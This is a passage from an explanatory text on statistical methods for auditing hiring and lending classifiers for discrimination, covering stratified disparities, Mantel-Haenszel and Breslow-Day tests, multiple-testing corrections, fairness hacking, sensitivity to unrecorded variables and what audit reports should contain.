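*disparity in a stratum = the group's share of those rejected − the group's share of those selected*

A positive disparity means that the group makes up a larger share of rejected applicants than of admitted ones. In Berkeley's six largest departments combined, women were 46.1% of rejected applicants and 31.7% of admitted ones, a disparity of +14.4 points. The disparities for departments A to F are −9.1, −0.9, +2.9, −2.0, +4.5 and −4.7 points. Their average, weighted by number of applicants, is −1.9 points, so the disparity nearly reverses, as it does with admission rates.

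The figures are hard to compare across strata, however. In department F, women's admission rate was only 1.1 points higher than men's, but the disparity is −4.7 because the department admitted so few people that a few more or fewer women would noticeably change women's share of those admitted. In department A, the difference in rates was 20.3 points and the disparity is −9.1. An auditor who uses this measure should also publish the selection rates.

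A more basic objection is that someone has to choose the strata before the court sees the figures. An average over city districts in *CHEZ* would have shown no disadvantage, and a judge might not have known what it left out. Wachter and colleagues intend the measure as a starting point for the court's assessment, not a replacement for it. That is a reasonable answer if the organisation also supplies the pooled disparity and the counts, so that claimants can propose different strata.

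### Whether group membership can be separated from its effects

The approaches described so far all assume that an auditor can distinguish a person's sex or race from things associated with it, such as choice of department. In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) reject this assumption.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann challenge the assumption that causal diagrams are *modular*, which means that an analyst can change one arrow while everything else keeps working as before. If a diagram has an arrow from sex to department, modularity lets us imagine removing it so that men and women choose the same departments, while "sex" keeps its meaning. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that expectations about which subjects women study, what work they do and how others treat them are part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society, rather than social effects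 of a trait that exists first. These expectations *constitute* the category in the way that the rules about how a bishop moves constitute a bishop in chess, where changing the rules would change what the piece is.

If this is right, the direct effect of sex with department held constant is much less useful, because it compares women with men after removing some of what makes sex socially important. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that discrimination is wrong because it acts on the social meaning of a group in a way we judge unjust. A university that gives few places and little money to fields associated with women might therefore discriminate by sex even if each department ignored applicants' sex. They argue that we need an account of what a category such as sex is before we can debate when acting on it is wrong.

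An auditor could object that this leaves nothing to calculate. If every feature associated with a group might be part of what defines the group, the theory doesn't show which features an employer may use. A court also needs to distinguish an employer that rejects women because they are women from one that requires a relevant qualification that fewer women have.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the causal approach doesn't avoid these moral questions either, because the analyst still has to decide which paths are unfair. They propose replacing diagrams of what a social category causes with diagrams of the features that make it up. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that, on their account, an analyst can convert an existing causal diagram into this kind, and the new diagram contains the information needed to debate which practices are discriminatory.

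The criticism directly challenges Kilbertus and colleagues' method, which classifies the causal paths that lead from group membership. It applies less to risk-adjusted regression, because Jung and colleagues measure differences between groups and don't try to estimate a causal effect of race, which they consider difficult or perhaps impossible to define. An auditor can still use any of the selection rates in the earlier tables, but should not describe the gap within departments as the effect of sex "itself".

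### Mortgage lending and the credit score

US mortgage lending shows how much depends on which differences count as justified. Lenders reject minority applicants more often than White ones, and they can plausibly attribute most of the gap to credit risk. For many years, researchers could not tell how much of the gap reflected risk, because the public records left out credit scores. In the 1990s, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected the missing information for their area and found that race still had an important effect on decisions, although a much smaller one than in the raw figures.

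Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2022) returned to the question in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, using confidential national records from 2018 and 2019. The records include credit scores, other risk factors and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, which assess applications without information about race. Minority applicants tended to have much lower credit scores and more debt relative to their means or the value of the home, and they were less likely to receive automated approval. The recorded risk factors accounted for most of the gap in denials, leaving about 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained.

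Bhutta and colleagues then asked whether the remaining gap came from loan officers treating applicants differently or from risk factors missing from the data. To find out, they used the recommendations of the automated systems, which use more information than the researchers had but not the applicant's race. The recommendations indicated that the missing risk factors explained at least some of the remaining gap. The researchers concluded that differential treatment had played a smaller role in recent years than earlier research suggested.

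Controlling for the factors in loan applications gives good evidence about whether lenders treated similar applications differently because of race, but it doesn't show that lenders were entitled to rely on every one of those factors. For example, Duke Power applied its diploma rule to everyone, so an analysis that controlled for diplomas would have found no discrimination.

Lenders can argue strongly that the credit score differs from a diploma, because it predicts default. The Federal Reserve's 2007 report to Congress on credit scoring found that scores predicted repayment within every racial group it examined. It also found that Black borrowers, on average, repaid less reliably than their scores predicted. On that evidence, the scores did not exaggerate Black borrowers' risk overall.

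Critics make two replies. The first is that a score can be right on average and still misjudge many individuals. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that lenders face more uncertainty about the default risk of historically disadvantaged groups, whose credit records often contain less information. They estimated that making scores equally precise for all groups would reduce the disparities in approval rates by about half. The second reply is that both credit scores and defaults reflect past discrimination in housing, jobs and lending, which left some families with less wealth to draw on. Someone who accepts this argument may deny that the score justifies unequal approval rates, however accurate it becomes.

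An auditor can test the first reply. In this invented example, a lender receives 1,000 applications from each group. It denies 5% of applicants with high scores and 30% of those with low scores, whatever their group. Some applicants with low scores have paid their rent on time for years, which the score ignores, and they default as rarely as applicants with high scores.

| | Group A: denied / applied | Group B: denied / applied |
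|---|---|---|
| High score, low risk | 40 / 800 (5%) | 25 / 500 (5%) |
| Low score, reliable rent record, low risk | 15 / 50 (30%) | 90 / 300 (30%) |
| Low score, other applicants, high risk | 45 / 150 (30%) | 60 / 200 (30%) |
| Total | 100 / 1,000 (10%) | 175 / 1,000 (17.5%) |

The pooled gap is 7.5 points. Controlling for credit score removes it, since the lender treats people with the same score alike. But among low-risk applicants, the lender denies 55 of 850 in group A (6.5%) and 115 of 800 in group B (14.4%). Standardising both groups to the risk levels of all applicants leaves a gap of 6.5 points.

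The credit score predicts default in this example, since everyone with a high score is low-risk. That justifies giving the score some weight, but it doesn't justify the whole gap. An auditor can run the same check on real loans by adding rent payments or other missing information to the risk model and counting how many applicants change risk level. If many of group B's applicants become low-risk, the lender has also found a less discriminatory way to choose its borrowers.

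## Testing many small strata and reporting the result

Stratifying by more variables makes the people in each stratum more alike, which removes more of the composition effect, but it also leaves fewer people to compare. If a lender split 2,000 applications by five score bands, four income bands and ten regions, it would have 200 strata with an average of ten applications each, most of them too small to reveal a gap.

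### How few people are too few

The table shows how large a gap must be to reach the usual z-statistic of 1.96 when a classifier selects half of all applicants.

| People in the two groups | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
| 15 and 15 | 36 points |
| 27 and 3 | 60 points |
| 100 and 100 | 14 points |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 4 points |

Auditors usually set a minimum number of people for a test. Bommasani and colleagues required 30 applicants per position who had reported their race, which still allows a split of 27 and 3. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) instead required 25 people in each group, which is safer. The z-test is also inaccurate for very small groups, so auditors use Fisher's exact test, which accounts for every way the same number of selections could have been divided between the groups.

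A small group can still provide evidence if the gap is large. In the Barcelona hiring audit, Galdón-Clavell found that non-binary candidates' shortlisting rate was 0.295 times men's, based on 285 cases. At men's rate of 11.89%, about 34 of the 285 would have been shortlisted, but the ratio implies only about 10. A shortfall that large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the cases are independent, but the evidence is weaker if a few people account for many of them.

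New York City's rules for hiring audits let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This could exclude a group of almost 20,000 people from a file of a million applications, but would keep a group of ten in a file of 500. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) objects that the rule can leave out the people most vulnerable to bias. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published under the city's law and found that auditors frequently left out impact ratios for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants and for American Indian or Alaska Native applicants. A minimum count would be a better rule than a percentage, and the auditor should publish the numbers for any group too small to test.

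Some strata contain only one group, so they offer no comparison and drop out of the tests below. An auditor should report how many decisions these strata contain. A group's absence can also be a finding. Barcelona's hiring records included nobody aged 55 or over, although people of that age made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Selection rates cannot reveal this absence because they can't be calculated for a group that isn't in the records.

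### When people's groups are unknown

Many applicants don't state their race or sex. In Barcelona, 24.0% of records had no gender, and 83% of the New York audits were missing race or sex for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change a group's selection rate if all of them belonged to that group:

*lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applied + unknown)*

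*highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)*

Suppose a classifier selects 90 of 200 known members of group B (45%) and 50% of the most selected group, for an impact ratio of 0.90. If the group of another 50 applicants is unknown, B's rate could range from 90/250 (36%) to 140/250 (56%), and the ratio from 0.72 to 1.12.

In the New York audits, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, that share fell to 28%.

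An auditor can narrow the limits by finding out how many of the unknown applicants were selected. If 25 of the 50 were, then in the worst case group B includes all 25 who were rejected and none of those selected. Its rate would be 90/225 (40%) and the ratio 0.80. In the best case, group B includes all 25 who were selected and none of those rejected, which gives a rate of 115/225 (51%) and a ratio of 1.02. Both cases keep the other group's rate fixed, as Gerchick and colleagues do.

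### Combining the strata

Several small strata can together provide strong evidence even if none does alone. The *Mantel-Haenszel* method combines them without mixing people from different strata. It uses each group's odds of selection, which are the number selected divided by the number rejected. The *odds ratio* is group A's odds divided by group B's.

In this invented example, each department has 100 applicants.

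| | Group A: selected / rejected | Group B: selected / rejected | Odds ratio | z-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 30 / 10 (75%) | 36 / 24 (60%) | 2.0 | 1.55 |
| Office | 24 / 36 (40%) | 10 / 30 (25%) | 2.0 | 1.55 |
| Total | 54 / 46 (54%) | 46 / 54 (46%) | 1.4 | 1.13 |

Neither department has a significant gap, and nor does the total, where group B's larger share of warehouse applicants hides part of its disadvantage. For each stratum, let *a* and *b* be the numbers of group A selected and rejected, *c* and *d* the same numbers for group B, and *n* the number of applicants. Then:

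*common odds ratio = the sum over strata of (a × d ÷ n) ÷ the sum over strata of (b × c ÷ n)*

The top is 30 × 24 ÷ 100 + 24 × 30 ÷ 100 = 14.4, and the bottom is 10 × 36 ÷ 100 + 36 × 10 ÷ 100 = 7.2, so the common odds ratio is 2.0. The test of whether chance could explain it has three steps:

1. Calculate how many of group A each department would select if it treated the groups alike. The warehouse selected 66 of its 100 applicants, so it would select 26.4 of A's 40. The office would select 20.4 of A's 60. The two departments actually selected 54, which is 7.2 more than the expected 46.8.
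2. Calculate the variance of the number selected in each department, which is (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*) ÷ (*n*² × (*n* − 1)). This is 5.44 in each, or 10.88 in total.
3. Square the difference and divide by the total variance. This gives 7.2² ÷ 10.88 = 4.76.

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the combined evidence shows a gap that an auditor would miss by testing each department separately or only the total. (Some software first subtracts 0.5 from the difference, which gives 4.13 here.) The method works even with hundreds of tiny strata, as long as enough of them contain both groups.

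An odds ratio of 2 doesn't mean that group A is twice as likely to be selected. The impact ratio for group B is 0.80 in the warehouse and 0.63 in the office, so an auditor should also publish standardised selection rates. If half of each group were in each department, the rates would be 57.5% for A and 42.5% for B. Their ratio is 0.74, which is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80, while the pooled ratio of 0.85 is above it.

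### Checking that the strata agree

A common odds ratio makes sense only if the strata have similar odds ratios, which the *Breslow-Day test* checks. In the earlier example of cancellation, the warehouse selected 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B, while the office selected 20 of 100 from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. The odds ratio is 2.25 for the warehouse and 0.375 for the office, but the common odds ratio is exactly 1 and the Mantel-Haenszel test statistic is zero.

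To carry out the Breslow-Day test, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Keep the totals in each stratum, and work out how many of group A would have been selected if the stratum had the common odds ratio. With a ratio of 1, the answer is 50 in the warehouse and 30 in the office. (For other ratios, this means solving a quadratic equation.)
2. Calculate the variance for each stratum, which is 1 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*), using the counts that would go with those answers. This gives 12.5 and 10.5.
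3. Square the difference between the actual and calculated numbers, divide by the variance, and add up the results. This gives 10² ÷ 12.5 + 10² ÷ 10.5 = 17.5.

For two strata the 5% threshold is again 3.84, so the departments clearly disagree. An auditor who published only the common odds ratio would report parity to group B's warehouse applicants and group A's office applicants, both of whom are at a disadvantage. The auditor should report each department separately.

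Berkeley's six largest departments also fail this test. The common odds ratio is 0.90 for men relative to women, and the Mantel-Haenszel statistic is only 1.5, which isn't significant. But the Breslow-Day statistic is 18.8, against a threshold of 11.1 for six strata, and department A contributes 13.9 of it. Reporting only "no significant difference between men and women" would leave out the 20-point gap in department A.

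The test is unreliable when the strata are very small, and a non-significant result may only mean that there was too little data to detect disagreement. It also compares only odds ratios, and strata with equal odds ratios can have different impact ratios, as in the example with 200 applicants. If every gap favours the same group but the gaps differ in size, a standardised average is still informative, provided the auditor also reports the range.

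### Correcting for many tests

An auditor who tests 100 positions at the 5% level should expect about five significant results even if there are no real gaps. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides 5% by the number of tests but can miss many real gaps. The *Benjamini-Hochberg correction*, which Bommasani and colleagues used for the pymetrics positions, is less strict. It is designed to keep false alarms to 5% of the significant results on average.

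The auditor sorts the *p-values* from smallest to largest. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the classifier treated the groups alike. Each is then compared with its own threshold, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05. Suppose there are eight positions:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Within threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | Yes |
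| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.01875 | No |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.03125 | No |
| 6 | 0.150 | 0.0375 | No |
| 7 | 0.420 | 0.04375 | No |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.05 | No |

The auditor finds the lowest row in the table that meets its threshold, which is the fourth, and counts that row and every row above it as significant. The third row therefore counts even though it misses its own threshold. Without any correction, five rows would be significant, and with the Bonferroni correction, only one would be.

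The correction is useful for judging the whole list of jobs, but some readers care about only one. An applicant rejected for a job wants to know about that job, and the number of other jobs in the audit has no bearing on it. Bommasani and colleagues similarly point out that a regulator may choose to investigate particular employers, so the uncorrected results may be equally relevant. These include the 54 positions where adverse impact on Black applicants was significant only before correction.

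A vendor could also exploit the correction by adding eight more positions with p-values above 0.05 to the list. This would halve every threshold and leave only the first position significant, even though the evidence about the other three would be unchanged. Publishing both sets of results and the number of tests protects readers from this tactic and from a long list of false alarms.

The usual adverse impact test compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, which the auditor can identify only after seeing the results. With several groups, one will often have the highest rate by chance, so the p-values tend to be somewhat too small. An auditor can avoid this by choosing the comparison group in advance or by simulating the whole procedure, including the choice of comparison group.

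### Picking strata to get a verdict

In the example with 200 applicants, the employer could truthfully report that it found no significant gap in either department or in the total, and leave out the combined test. Firms can also merge strata until a gap looks small, or condition on a variable whose values they influence. A critic can search through subgroups until one shows a gap.

Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare two practices with p-hacking, in which a scientist tries different analyses until one gives a significant result. One is adding or dropping the traits to be tested, and the other is switching between fairness measures. With 1,000 random traits, as in one of their simulated datasets, about 50 would appear significant at the 5% level by chance. But a company under audit may prefer an insignificant result, and corrections for multiple tests don't protect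 against that because they make insignificant results more common.

Searching for convenient strata is becoming easier. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau, Fariha and colleagues, 2025) describes software that finds subgroups where a gap is largest or reversed. In its example, an American health survey, 37% of men and 45% of other people often felt nervous. Among divorced people aged 51 to 63 whose doctors had advised them to exercise, the figures were 47% and 43%. The method requires each subgroup to be reasonably large, and it can help an auditor locate a real problem. However, a reversal found by searching thousands of subgroups is much weaker evidence than the same reversal in a subgroup chosen beforehand.

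Even an honest auditor has to make many choices. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) evaluated models that predict who has public health insurance. They varied whether they compared each racial group separately or the majority with everyone else, whether they kept the smallest groups, and which people they included, such as only residents of Los Angeles. The same model could get very different fairness scores across the 28 combinations of these choices.

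Rules don't always narrow an auditor's options. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York's rules let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The best remedy is a written plan, filed with a regulator or another neutral party before anyone calculates a rate. It should name each conditioning variable and the reason for using it, and set the boundaries of the strata, the minimum counts, the tests and the rule for reaching a verdict. Meding and Hagendorff recommend adopting this kind of registration from science. The auditor may still explore other strata afterwards, but should label the results as exploratory and test them on new data. If no new data are available, the auditor can search half the records and test any finding on the other half.

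A plan is less reliable if its author already knows the results. Vendors often analyse their own data first, so an auditor should ask for those analyses and disclose them. As a further safeguard, Simson and colleagues propose publishing the results of every plausible combination of choices. This shows whether a verdict depends on one convenient choice, but the auditor still has to defend the main analysis, because the results don't show which choice is right and a firm could pad the list with weak alternatives that all favour it.

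### How strong an unrecorded variable would have to be

A firm may respond to a stratified gap by saying that the groups differ in something the auditor didn't record. Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues dealt with the same objection in 1959, when sceptics suggested that a hidden trait might explain why smokers got lung cancer more often.

Suppose a classifier selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B in the same stratum, so the ratio of the selection rates is 1.5. The firm says that a certificate explains this, and that the classifier treats people with the same certificate status alike. Let *p* be the share of group A with the certificate, *q* the share of group B, and *R* the number of times by which the certificate multiplies the chance of selection. The certificate alone would then produce this ratio:

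*ratio of selection rates = (1 + p × (R − 1)) ÷ (1 + q × (R − 1))*

The ratio can't exceed *R*, because its top is at most *R* and its bottom is at least 1. It also can't exceed *p* ÷ *q*, because adding 1 to the top and bottom of a fraction greater than 1 brings it closer to 1. To explain the whole gap, the certificate must therefore be at least 1.5 times as common in group A and raise the chance of selection at least 1.5-fold. This requirement is called *Cornfield's condition*.

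If 70% of group A and 50% of group B have the certificate, it is only 1.4 times as common in A, so it can't explain the gap, however much it affects selection.

Meeting the condition isn't enough to explain the full ratio of 1.5. Suppose 60% of A and 30% of B have the certificate, and it doubles the chance of selection. Both factors are then 2, but they produce a ratio of only 1.6 ÷ 1.3 = 1.23. With those shares, the certificate would have to multiply the chance of selection by 4.3 to produce a ratio of 1.5. If the two factors are equal, each has to be at least about 2.4 to explain the full ratio.

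The observed ratio is uncertain, so an auditor should repeat the calculation with the lower end of its confidence interval. If the lower end is 1.1, a much weaker variable could reduce the gap to a size that chance might explain. A variable strong enough to explain the gap may still not justify it, for example if the firm decided who received the certificate.

An unrecorded variable can affect a classifier's decision only through the inputs. An auditor who can run the classifier may therefore be able to do better than estimate what such a variable could explain.

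### Designs that make comparisons more equal

An auditor can run several classifiers on the same people. A deterministic classifier always gives the same output for the same inputs, so the auditor can find out how it would have classified people who never applied for the job. This design gives every classifier the same applicants, whereas standardisation uses arithmetic to give groups the same mix of strata.

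Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to do this for 1,000 randomly chosen applicants and obtained results for 939 of them from 495 models. They wanted to study repeated rejection, not adverse impact. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models. In a more realistic simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions before their chance of being rejected from all of them fell below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

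An auditor could use the same design to compare racial gaps between models. If one model showed a large gap and another didn't, differences in who applied could not be the reason. The sample would have to be bigger. Among pymetrics applicants, 3.6% reported being Black and 14.2% White, so a sample of 939 people would include about 34 Black and 134 White applicants. With groups that size and selection rates near 50%, a gap of less than 19 points would not be statistically significant. The auditor could include more people from small groups.

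This design doesn't test each model on the actual applicants for its job. A model for selecting warehouse workers might show a gap among all the vendor's applicants but none among warehouse applicants. The design separates the model's effect from the applicant pool's, but it doesn't show whether a gap is justified, because the groups in the common sample may differ in relevant abilities. It also requires the vendor's cooperation and inputs that every model can use. The pymetrics models could share applicants because most of the games were the same for every position.

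A second approach uses paired jobs that require the same qualifications. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, studied the algorithms that decide which users see an ad. Earlier researchers had shown that Facebook delivered some job ads mostly to men or mostly to women, but the company could have replied that the users differed in qualifications.

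To rule out qualifications as the explanation, Imana and colleagues advertised two similar jobs to the same audience at the same time, at companies that employed different shares of women. For example, 98% of Domino's delivery drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. Any difference in qualifications between the men and women in the audience should affect both ads equally, so it could not be the reason if the Instacart ad reached a larger share of women.

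The audit covered pairs of ads for drivers, software engineers and sales staff, with three audiences for each pair. On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant difference in the direction expected from the companies' existing workforces. On LinkedIn, only one difference was significant, but barely, and it ran in the opposite direction. Nine independent tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so that single result is weak evidence.

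When Imana and colleagues asked Facebook to show the ads to as many people as possible, instead of to those most likely to respond, the differences became smaller. But at least two of the three comparisons for each kind of job were still significant, so the advertiser's choice of goal didn't fully explain the results.

This design only compares the two ads, so if a platform showed both mostly to men, the auditor would find no difference. It also covers only who sees an ad, not who applies or gets the job. It relies on the auditor's judgement that the two jobs need the same qualifications. On LinkedIn, the researchers had to infer users' sex from their county, and the platform withheld the location of 31% to 43% of the people reached.

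An auditor can apply the same idea to applicants by sending employers invented CVs with similar qualifications but different names. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 such applications to 108 large US companies, in a study that Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed. This method shows how employers respond to a name, but it can't detect bias in a tool that doesn't use names. It also wouldn't work for pymetrics, because someone has to play the games.

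Designs like these can also avoid the selection bias in existing records that Pfohl and colleagues warn about, because the auditor chooses the people or the ads.

### What the report must contain

Many published audits don't give readers enough information to check the verdict. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the New York audits, and in 86% they could not identify the date when the employer first used the tool. One auditor created applicants' scores with a random number generator. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the law requires.

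Readers also need to know how much a result would change if the auditor repeated the audit. Tomar tested this with audits that recommend one of five ways to train a model. Repeating the audit with all the race and sex labels but a different random seed, which also changed the sample, altered the recommendation in 53.8% of comparisons. Hiding some or all of the labels altered it in 37.3%. Without the first figure, a reader would attribute ordinary instability to the missing labels.

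Tomar also recommends publishing accuracy for the whole population and for the worst-served group. One method of equalising error rates narrowed the gaps between groups but reduced accuracy by 13.3 points both overall and for the worst-served group. A reader who saw only the narrower gaps would think the model had improved.

A report on a stratified audit should therefore include:

1. The tool and its version, the employer, the job, the selection stage, the threshold and the dates. In Barcelona, the gender gap in shortlisting fell from 6.5 points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so a single figure for the whole period would describe neither year.
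2. The source of the data, including whether the applicants were real and how many of them applied to this employer.
3. The numbers selected and rejected for each group in each stratum and in total, including groups too small to test. For error rates, this means all four counts of right and wrong decisions. If small numbers could identify someone, the auditor can give them to the regulator in confidence.
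4. The number of people whose group is unknown, how many of them were selected, whether some groups are more likely to be missing, and the limits this puts on each ratio.
5. The plan, with its date, the reason for each conditioning variable, who set that variable's values, and any later changes.
6. The size of each gap with a confidence interval, the p-values before and after correction, and the number of tests, including those the auditor decided not to feature.
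7. The result of the test for agreement between strata, and a common estimate only if the strata are similar enough.
8. How common and how influential an unrecorded variable would have to be to explain the gap.
9. The rule that led to the verdict, with "too little data to tell" as a possible outcome. For any stratum that passes, the auditor should also state the smallest gap the test could have detected.
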